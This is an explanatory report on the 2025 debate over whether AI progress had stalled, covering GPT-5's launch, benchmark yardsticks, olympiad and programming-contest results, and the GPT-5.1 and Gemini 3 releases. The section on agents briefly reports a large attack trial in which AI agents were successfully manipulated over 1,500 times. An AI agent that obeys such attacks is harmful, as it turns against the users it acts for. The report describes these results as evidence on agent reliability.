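# The late-2025 AI model releases and the claim that progress had stalled

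## What people meant by a stall, August to October 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its AI model GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Over the following weeks, much of the press and several well-known researchers concluded that AI progress had slowed or stopped. The leading companies then released four new models within thirty days: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 12 November, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later that month, and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. By February 2026 many commentators had changed their minds.

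In 2025, different people used "AI progress has stalled" to make at least seven different claims, for different reasons. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each has to be judged separately. For example, a model may get much better at programming without adding to the average firm's profits.

### How companies build the models

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Companies train them in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text and other data. It picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill, but it is awkward to use.

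Post-training then shapes the pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that either runs or crashes, but much harder for a legal brief. OpenAI used post-training to produce o1 (December 2024), a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers.

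A coding agent is a model running inside software that lets it read files, write and run code, and correct its mistakes over many steps. When asked to fix a bug, a chatbot returns code for the user to try, while an agent opens the project, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. An agent's performance depends on the surrounding software as well as on the model.

### The launch of GPT-5

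GPT-4, released in March 2023, was so much better than its predecessors that people came to expect an equally large improvement from GPT-5. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 was delayed. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a newsletter account of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025 and announced a further delay in April. Meanwhile, he kept raising expectations. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. Just before the launch he posted an image of the Death Star from *Star Wars*, and at the launch he likened GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

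OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a more modest design, with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. Users began posting GPT‑5's blunders within hours. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who had criticised language models for years, collected many of them in *GPT-5* (2025) and called the release "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus also identified at least two launch graphs whose bars did not match their numbers.

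The router also hurt GPT-5's reception. In a post reprinted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, unless they paid and knew which version to pick. GPT-5 topped the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, at its highest effort setting but ranked below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. OpenAI had also withdrawn its previous models without warning, including GPT-4o, to which some users had grown attached. Some 3,000 people petitioned to get an older model back, and OpenAI agreed. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* recounts that, over dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman conceded that the company had "screwed some things up". He added that revenue from developers who build on OpenAI's models had roughly doubled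 in 48 hours.

Most of these complaints concern a product. They say little about how capable the best version was, and for that people turned to measurements.

### Four yardsticks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a written description of the fault, and its repair must pass tests it has not seen. The score is the share of faults repaired, and it depends on how the test is run. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the 477 tasks it ran. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower the score to about 71.5%. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, gives 65% for the same model, probably because he drew on a test with different agent software. When companies test their own models, a lead of two or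 three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers wanted puzzles that people find easy but that a model cannot solve from memory. GPT-5 scored 9.9% at its launch, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 16%. Scores this low leave plenty of room to show progress, but only on puzzles of this sort.

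The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in programming, and establish how long each takes a skilled person. They run a model on all of them and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person takes. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. So a horizon of two hours means that the model has about a 50% chance of success on tasks of this kind that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model runs for two hours or can do any two-hour job. A stricter success rate, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon.

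Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It borrows a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Epoch fits these values to all the known scores at once. This puts two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so scores can be compared by difference but not by ratio. The index omits anything that matters at work but that the benchmarks don't measure.

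### 1. The best models had nearly stopped improving

Marcus wrote that GPT-4 had seemed a radical advance on GPT-3, while GPT-5 was barely better than the month-old Grok 4 and worse than it on ARC-AGI-2. In *New Scientist*, Alex Wilkins argued that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

Lovely asked Wilkins which benchmarks he had in mind, and Wilkins gave two. On MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. But because the maximum score is 100%, GPT-5 could not have repeated GPT-4's 67-point gain. GPT-4 failed a third of the HumanEval exercises, a threefold reduction from GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed about one in fifteen, a fivefold reduction from GPT-4.

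Lovely's larger complaint was that people had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, which was almost three years older, but GPT-5 with whatever a competitor had released the month before. Rivals were now releasing strong models almost monthly, so any single release would look small even if the yearly gain was large. He preferred METR's time horizons, which rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4, a factor of 33, and then to two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 27. Lovely interpreted this as a relative slowdown, but the second gap was five months shorter, so the monthly pace was about the same.

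The outright claim that progress had stalled was rare outside headlines. Marcus himself allowed "real progress on some dimensions". Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote in The Conversation (2025) only that GPT-5 *might* mark the end of building ever more complicated models. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus shows how quickly the press cited that cautious sentence in support of his own view.

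### 2. Larger pretraining runs no longer paid

Cal Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), in *The New Yorker*, made the fullest argument that progress had stalled. It starts in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published "scaling laws" stating that language models improve predictably with their size and the amount of training. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this, and the industry came to believe that it could reach AGI by spending more. Then OpenAI trained a large successor under the code name Orion. *The Information* reported in November 2024 that Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it did not clearly outperform its competitors either.

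Newport says the companies therefore turned to post-training. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and says no amount of tuning will turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He describes GPT-5 as a package of tuned products. In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), he said that making models bigger and training them longer had "stopped working across the board". Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, an essay for *The New York Times*, added two cases: Meta's very large Llama 4, and Grok 4, which had 100 times the training of Grok 2 and was only moderately better. But Newport says xAI had moved to post-training by then, so it is unclear whether Grok 4 is evidence against pretraining or post-training.

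Newport also describes the scaling law as a steep curve shaped like a hockey stick, which is misleading. Kaplan's team found that a model's prediction error falls as a small power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computing therefore reduces the error by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. The law implied diminishing returns from the start. Nobody had a theory of how much useful ability each reduction would bring, and the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may have led people to expect too much.

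Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a different explanation for the absence of much larger models. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before. On that trend, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less computing than Orion, which OpenAI had finally released as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, reckoned that OpenAI had around 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025 and that a run on trend would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably many more, for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Reasoning training offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Josh You did not expect a run of 10^27 operations before 2027.

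If this is right, GPT-5's size shows that OpenAI had better uses for its chips that year, but not that a much bigger model would have been hardly any better. Newport's evidence for that second claim is Orion and Grok 3, which is suggestive but thin. Transformer also quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University as saying that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result that needed better algorithms. The two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Both thought that pretraining had stopped driving progress in 2025, but they differed on whether it would start again.

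### 3. Gains showed on benchmarks and in contests but not in use

Newport granted that GPT-5 wrote better code and that some benchmarks captured this, but he objected that the improvements felt narrow, like a software update. He quoted Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies saying that 2025 models were a lot more useful than 2024 models.

A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks a computer can score, and benchmarks are made of such tasks, so one would expect the gains to be concentrated there. Newport's published evidence is less direct, because it concerns how far the models' skills extend rather than whether anyone got more work done. In June 2025, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles fell to zero once the complexity passed a modest threshold. A group at Arizona State University called the models' step-by-step reasoning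 a "brittle mirage" that fails outside the range of the training data.

OpenAI's partial answer was that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on the company's internal test of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations. But that test is one more benchmark. The best support for the claim appears in Lovely's defence of AI progress, which mentions two pieces of METR research. In one, AI tools seemed to reduce programmers' productivity while the programmers believed that the tools were helping. In the other, code that passed automated tests, the kind SWE-bench Verified relies on, still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it.

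### 4. Agents were too unreliable for real work, and would stay so for years

The companies had raised this expectation themselves. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. An agent in this wider sense does things on a person's behalf, such as booking travel or keeping accounts. On 5 August, two days before GPT-5's release, Goldman (2025) reported in *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* that agents still had a long way to go.

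Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, argued that tasks with many steps give agents many chances for error. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. Marcus pointed to a test by the company Penrose, in which models tracked account balances over a year of real data and their errors compounded, and to a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work, in which agents failed up to 70% of the time on some tasks. Agents were also easy to attack. In one large trial, attacks on even the most secure system succeeded 1.45% of the time, for a total of more than 1,500 successful attacks.

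The compounding argument assumes that an agent never notices its mistakes. That may be nearly true in bookkeeping, where a wrong balance looks much like a right one, but a coding agent can run the program and see it crash. Marcus made an exception for "very narrow use cases" but did not count programming as a success. He quoted Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, who compared AI to a new credit card for running up technical debt, meaning code that works today but costs more to maintain later.

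Marcus expected the gap between demonstration and reality to last for years. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of a "Decade of the Agent", a phrase Newport later quoted in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

### 5. Nobody was fixing hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Earlier in 2025 Marcus had argued that there was no principled solution to hallucinations and that nobody could build reliable agents without one. After GPT-5 launched, he wrote that it still hallucinated, as every earlier model had.

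OpenAI claimed large improvements for GPT-5. It said that with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and that the reasoning version's answers were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. OpenAI also tested the models on questions about images after removing the images. o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are the company's own tests, and the 45% and 80% figures are relative reductions, so they don't show how often the models were wrong. An 80% reduction could mean a drop from 5% to 1% or from 30% to 6%.

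By September, Marcus conceded that GPT-5 hallucinated "at a lower rate". The remaining objection is that its answers are not guaranteed to be true. Users who cannot tell which answers are false still have to check them all, and they may even be tempted to stop checking because errors are rarer.

### 6. Businesses saw little return

In August, MIT's Project NANDA published a report on AI in business. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI, and 95% of them reported no effect on profit and loss from their formal investments. The 95% figure became one of the most quoted numbers of the episode.

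The report is a poor argument for a stall in the technology. Its lead author, Aditya Challapally, discussed the findings with Fortune (2025). His team mainly blamed a "learning gap" in the tools and the organisations rather than the quality of the models. The team also found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. Workers were evidently getting some benefit from the models that a count of formal projects would miss.

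The technology analyst Ed Zitron made a separate argument based on spending. By his count, the seven largest American technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI-related capital in eighteen months, against AI revenues of about $35 billion. He told Newport that generative AI was "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market". Those figures bear on whether investors would get their money back. The investment could lose money even if models kept improving quickly, and if models stopped improving, it could still pay off slowly as firms learned to use them.

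### 7. Language models would not reach human-level generality without new ideas

This claim predates GPT-5. In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) disputed the view that today's models would transform the economy even if all progress stopped. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own production work. He argued that large firms were holding back because it was hard to get normal human labour out of the models, not because the firms were stodgy. He attributed the difficulty to basic abilities the models lacked, above all continual learning. A new employee improves over months by remembering corrections and learning how the workplace runs, whereas a language model does not change after training, and a user can only give it more notes to read.

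In September, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, went further and called language models a dead end. In the summary that accompanies Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel says Sutton's position is that these models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough, and a new architecture will be needed that learns continually, as people and animals do.

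Marcus also wanted new ideas, but different ones. He proposed that researchers build explicit "world models" that track people and objects, give systems some innate grasp of time, space and causality, and combine neural networks with older symbolic AI, which works by rules and logic. He told Newport that AGI might come as early as the 2030s with such techniques.

Even if Sutton is right about where language models will end up, they could keep improving for years at everything that does not require learning on the job, so the next model would not necessarily be a disappointment. One reader made a related point in a comment on the blog version of Newport's article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* The reader wrote that it is possible language models won't improve much, but that this is a very different claim from the one in the title, because AI is much broader than language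 models.

### How the claims ran together

Few people kept these apart. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong and that predictions of mass job loss were overhyped. Shortly afterwards, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Lovely treats the stall story as having had policy consequences, and he may be right, but his evidence is mostly the order of events.

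He has a firmer case against the *Financial Times*, which asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The paper quoted Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, on why people might now care more about applications than about AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". Brundage posted the full quotation, and the paper amended the article.

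In an October post, Marcus declared "game over" for the idea that AGI was imminent. Daily Planet's summary presented GPT-5's poor showing and Sutton's doubts as proof of the same thing, though Sutton's objection would have applied equally if GPT-5 had pleased everyone.

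## Results in mathematics and programming contests, July to December 2025

On 19 July 2025, less than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the same score two days later. Other contest results followed through the autumn. AI systems were starting to score alongside the best young mathematicians and programmers while the press was writing about a stall.

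### The mathematical olympiad

The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Every answer needs a full written proof and earns up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold. According to Scientific American, a gold medal in 2025 required 35 points, the equivalent of five perfect answers.

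Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that the IMO's coordinators officially graded Google's proofs by the criteria they apply to students. The system, which explores several approaches in parallel before settling on an answer, solved five problems perfectly and scored 35. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28, enough for silver, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems then ran for two to three days. The 2025 system worked from the ordinary wording and finished within the contestants' time limit. Google had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on IMO problems. The IMO confirmed only the answers and did not examine the system or how Google ran it.

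OpenAI arranged its own grading. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reprints the announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company. The model sat the same two sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. The model also scored 35, on the same five problems.

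OpenAI published the proofs behind its claim of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so any competent mathematician could check them. Outsiders could not check how many drafts the model wrote, how much computing it used, or whether anyone chose among the results. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* is therefore only partly right to object that nobody could verify the claim while the model stayed unreleased. OpenAI had earlier claimed that o3 solved over 25% of a set of advanced mathematics problems, but Epoch AI then found that it solved about 10%.

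Neither system was available to the public. Google said it would release a version to selected testers and later to subscribers to its Ultra plan. OpenAI said it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

### The programming contests

Also in July, an OpenAI model came second in the "heuristic" world final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, after running for ten hours without human help. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose own agent enters these contests, describes them as a single complex optimisation problem modelled on industrial work such as logistics or production scheduling. Contestants try to find the best solution they can, since a perfect one is usually out of reach. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, beat the model by about 9.5%.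 The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI sponsored the event and did not reveal which model it had used.

In August, OpenAI entered the online track of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students, and only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI narrowly missed bronze in 2024, despite fine-tuning a model heavily for the contest and building a complicated set of handmade tests around it. In 2025 it used several general reasoning models and a simple procedure for choosing among their answers. The strongest was its International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) model, which it had not modified.

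At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku on 4 September, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. Only completely correct programs scored, ties were broken on speed, and the top four teams won gold. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely under the organisers' supervision, starting ten minutes after the students. It solved ten problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The ten included one, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, that no student team solved.

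OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems in the university programming contest, and the best human team solved eleven. According to the statement reprinted by Willison (2025), the system's first submission was correct on eleven problems, and it solved the hardest on the ninth try. OpenAI competed in an onsite track for AI, and the contest's judging system marked its programs alongside the students', according to a company post quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition*. Google's and OpenAI's systems could both run and test their code before submitting it, which neither had done at the IMO.

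Google sold only a lightweight version of its system. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced eleven of the twelve correct answers, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last problem. GPT-5 had disappointed the public four weeks earlier, yet it solved as many problems as the best human team. But the experimental model chose which answers to submit, and no subscriber could have reproduced that arrangement.

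### Scores on problems already published

Many other contest claims from this period were based on running a model on the problems after the event. Even when reported honestly, such scores can mean less than those earned during the contest, for three reasons.

Results are harder to interpret when a company tests its model outside the contest. Solutions appear online soon after a contest and may be in the training data of later models. A company can say it filtered them out, but outsiders rarely see the training data. A model tested this way can also run for days, as Google's did in 2024.

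The third is the number of attempts. If an examiner counts the best of four tries, a model that solves a problem one time in five has about a 59% chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). MathArena ran publicly available models on the 2025 IMO problems. The models predated the contest, so contamination was not a concern. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem and earned substantial partial credit on two more. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains in a footnote that for each of four tries the model compared 32 of its own solutions in a knockout, so each score drew on up to 128 drafts. The experimental models at the IMO had one submission per problem.

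The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November and reported that the model had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, the main mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. On 1 December it reported gold-level scores for a variant of its V3.2 model on the 2025 IMO, IOI and ICPC, with ten of twelve problems solved at the ICPC. DeepSeek ran all these tests itself, on problems that had been public for months. Its claims were easier to check than OpenAI's in one respect, because anyone with enough hardware could download the models and repeat the tests.

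The start-up Axiom Math ran its system on the problems from the Putnam competition of 6 December 2025. The system writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. According to the company, the system had solved eight of the twelve problems when the students' time ran out, nine by the next day, and all twelve some days later. Only the eight solved within the time limit can fairly be compared with the students' scores.

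The results of ARC Prize 2025, a contest on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, came out the same week. Entries had to run offline on a small fixed computing budget, which ruled out the frontier models. The winning team scored about 24%, far below the 85% needed for the grand prize. That score shows what small, cheap systems could do. It is not comparable with the large companies' ARC-AGI-2 scores from the same time, because their models had no such limit.

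Google took about seven months to bring its best system to customers, giving Ultra subscribers an upgraded Deep Think in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* lists gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO and on the written parts of the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. The problems were old by then, so the scores don't prove that the product matched the July system, but they suggest that the gap between laboratory systems and products had become fairly small.

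### Why the medals did not stop the talk of a stall

The simplest reason the contest results did not end talk of a stall is that almost nobody could try the winning systems. Wei's IMO announcement said that GPT-5 was coming soon but warned that it was a different model from the one that had competed. In August, ChatGPT users got GPT-5 and its router, and they judged progress by that. This was reasonable for users, but it was bound to put their estimate of the technology several months behind.

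A second reason is that a computer can mark the answers in a programming contest, which makes such contests well suited to reinforcement learning. Lin and Cheng say that Google used reinforcement learning to train Gemini on some of the hardest coding problems available. The programming medals are therefore consistent with Newport's view that the recent gains were narrow.

But this explanation does not cover the IMO, where a proof in ordinary language can run to pages and take experts hours to grade. OpenAI's Noam Brown made this point in a thread that Willison quotes, contrasting the IMO with AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. He said the company had found new techniques that made models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks", but he did not describe them. In November, DeepSeek described a method in which it trained one model to grade proofs and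 used those grades as the reward for another model that wrote them. So reinforcement learning was no longer limited to tasks with an answer key. It is less clear how far this extends beyond mathematics, since lawyers, for example, agree far less on what makes a brief good than mathematicians do on what makes a proof valid.

Specialists also learned less from the medals than the headlines implied. Epoch AI's analysis, published on 7 August, the day GPT-5 launched, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. His scale runs from 5 for an easy olympiad problem to 50 for what he calls a brutal one. An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Both companies' systems solved the first five but did not find the right final answer to the sixth.

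That left almost nothing to learn about the range in between, where new ability would have shown up. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because they produced five proofs without a logical gap, each in a single submission.

The easiest problem asked how lines of certain kinds can cover a triangular arrangement of points. A person looking at the picture can see that, except in the smallest case, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same puzzle one size smaller, so only the smallest case needs solving. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they could not picture the triangle. No publicly available model in MathArena's test solved this problem.

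### Do contest wins show general progress?

The argument that the contest results show general progress rests on how the systems changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Google needed special-purpose provers and human translators for mathematics, and OpenAI needed handcrafted methods for programming. A year later OpenAI used the same language model in a mathematics contest and then a programming contest, without retraining it in between. Brown pointed out that researchers used to spend years on an AI that mastered Go or poker and did little else.

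Sceptics can reasonably reply that mathematics and programming contests are similar. Both use short, self-contained problems that are certain to have a solution, and both reward the same careful chains of reasoning. Doing well in both does not show that a model can keep a company's accounts or decide which problem deserves attention. Some models described as "general-purpose" also received a good deal of preparation, such as the tips Google gave its model for the IMO.

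Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive puzzle benchmark, but only tied with two rivals on Witness, an independent set of puzzles. Kaliaperumal thinks that training on similar material may explain the difference. The paper also shows a steep rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, so the gains extended beyond puzzles and contests.

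On balance, the 2025 contest results are strong evidence against the first stall claim, that the best models had nearly stopped improving, at least in mathematics and programming. They bear less on the claims about everyday usefulness and business returns. They also count against the view, held by Marcus and others, that models were unlikely to carry out many steps without a mistake. A model that gets five long proofs right at the first attempt either catches its errors or makes very few. But those proofs took hours rather than weeks, and the problems contained no misleading information, such as deceptive emails, so the results don't show how reliable models are under those conditions.

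### The 2026 contests

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social-media firm Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each announced that their AI had achieved a perfect score of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 students also got full marks, so no AI system outscored the top students. The gold-medal cutoff was 29 points, six lower than in 2025, which suggests a harder paper.

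The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that, by Xiaohongshu's account, the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. The IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare the computing used or the number of attempts. Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was still in a test phase. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that the company promised to release it openly but gave no date.

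Several American and Chinese models have also received perfect scores, but in unofficial tests. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, including that of Anthropic's own system. Anthropic separately reported 42 for Claude Opus 5. Kaliaperumal lists this as the company's own result, obtained under its own protocol after the contest.

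The software company Cline tested eight models and also used AI graders. It disclosed in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* that it fixed faults in its testing software after seeing the first results. Given so many perfect or gold-level scores, the best models can probably now solve IMO problems routinely, but only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu scores went through the official process.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the exact algorithms division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, including two that no human solved. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. This was an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of these problems.

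Minaiev also said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that Thursday. OpenAI had held back its July 2025 contest model for months, but a year later customers waited only days for a comparable one. They still did not get the extra software that let the contest system use far more computing on each problem.

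## GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, 12 to 23 November 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, the next day. Reporters treated GPT-5.1 mostly as a fix for ChatGPT's conversational style. Gemini 3 got a much bigger reception, and some people took it as proof that pretraining had never stalled. The models' benchmark scores justify most of that difference, but they don't settle whether pretraining had stalled.

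### GPT-5.1 and adaptive reasoning

Reasoning models work through problems in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes time and computing power. GPT-5 often used tokens to reason about questions that hardly needed it. OpenAI gave developers the example of asking for the command that lists the packages installed with npm, a JavaScript tool. GPT-5 took about 250 tokens and ten seconds to give the one-line answer, while GPT-5.1 took about 50 tokens and two seconds.

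A question in ChatGPT still goes first to the router, which sends it to a fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, or a reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. Each model then adjusts how much it reasons to suit the question, which OpenAI calls adaptive reasoning. Instant can reason before answering a hard question, which OpenAI's default fast model had not done before. Thinking spends less time than GPT-5 Thinking on easy questions and more on hard ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), it was roughly twice as fast on the fastest tasks in a representative sample of ChatGPT use, and roughly twice as slow on the slowest. Developers also got a setting that turns reasoning off.

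This should have eased the problem that Mollick described in August, because the fast model could now do some reasoning when the router sent it a hard question. Much of the rest of the announcement concerned tone. OpenAI made the default style warmer and added "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" to the optional personalities. In August it had withdrawn its older models overnight, but this time it kept GPT-5 available to paying customers for three months.

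The announcement mentioned better results in mathematics and programming but had no table of scores. A table came when developers got access, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* reprints it. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1 repaired 76.3% of the faults and GPT-5 repaired 72.8%. GPT-5's launch score had covered only 477 of those tasks. GPT-5.1 also gained 2.4 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It did slightly worse than GPT-5 on three of the nine tests. The Decoder called GPT-5.1 a fine-tuning update.

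Press coverage of GPT-5.1 was polite. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.1 model gets a personality makeover and superior reasoning skills* (2025) gave the model's new personality more prominence than its new abilities and mentioned the mixed reviews that GPT-5 had received. Most of the scores had changed by less than three points in three months, which gave anyone who had decided in August that progress was slowing little reason to reconsider. Programmers were somewhat more impressed. In May 2026, Willison wrote that GPT-5.1 had briefly been the best model, in a month when the lead changed hands four times.

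### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and compaction

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specially for Codex, its coding agent. The main novelty was a way around the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window has to hold everything the agent works with, including the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and every error message. On a long job the window fills up, and the agent has to stop or lose the beginning of the job.

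In compaction, the model shortens its own history when a session nears the context limit, keeping the parts that matter most for the task. Codex then opens a fresh window that starts from the shortened history, and repeats this each time the window fills until the job is finished. The model may discard a detail it will need later, although an agent can at least reopen the files. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes Codex-Max as the company's first model trained to work this way, and reports that it kept going on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. That figure is running time, so it is not comparable with METR's time horizons.

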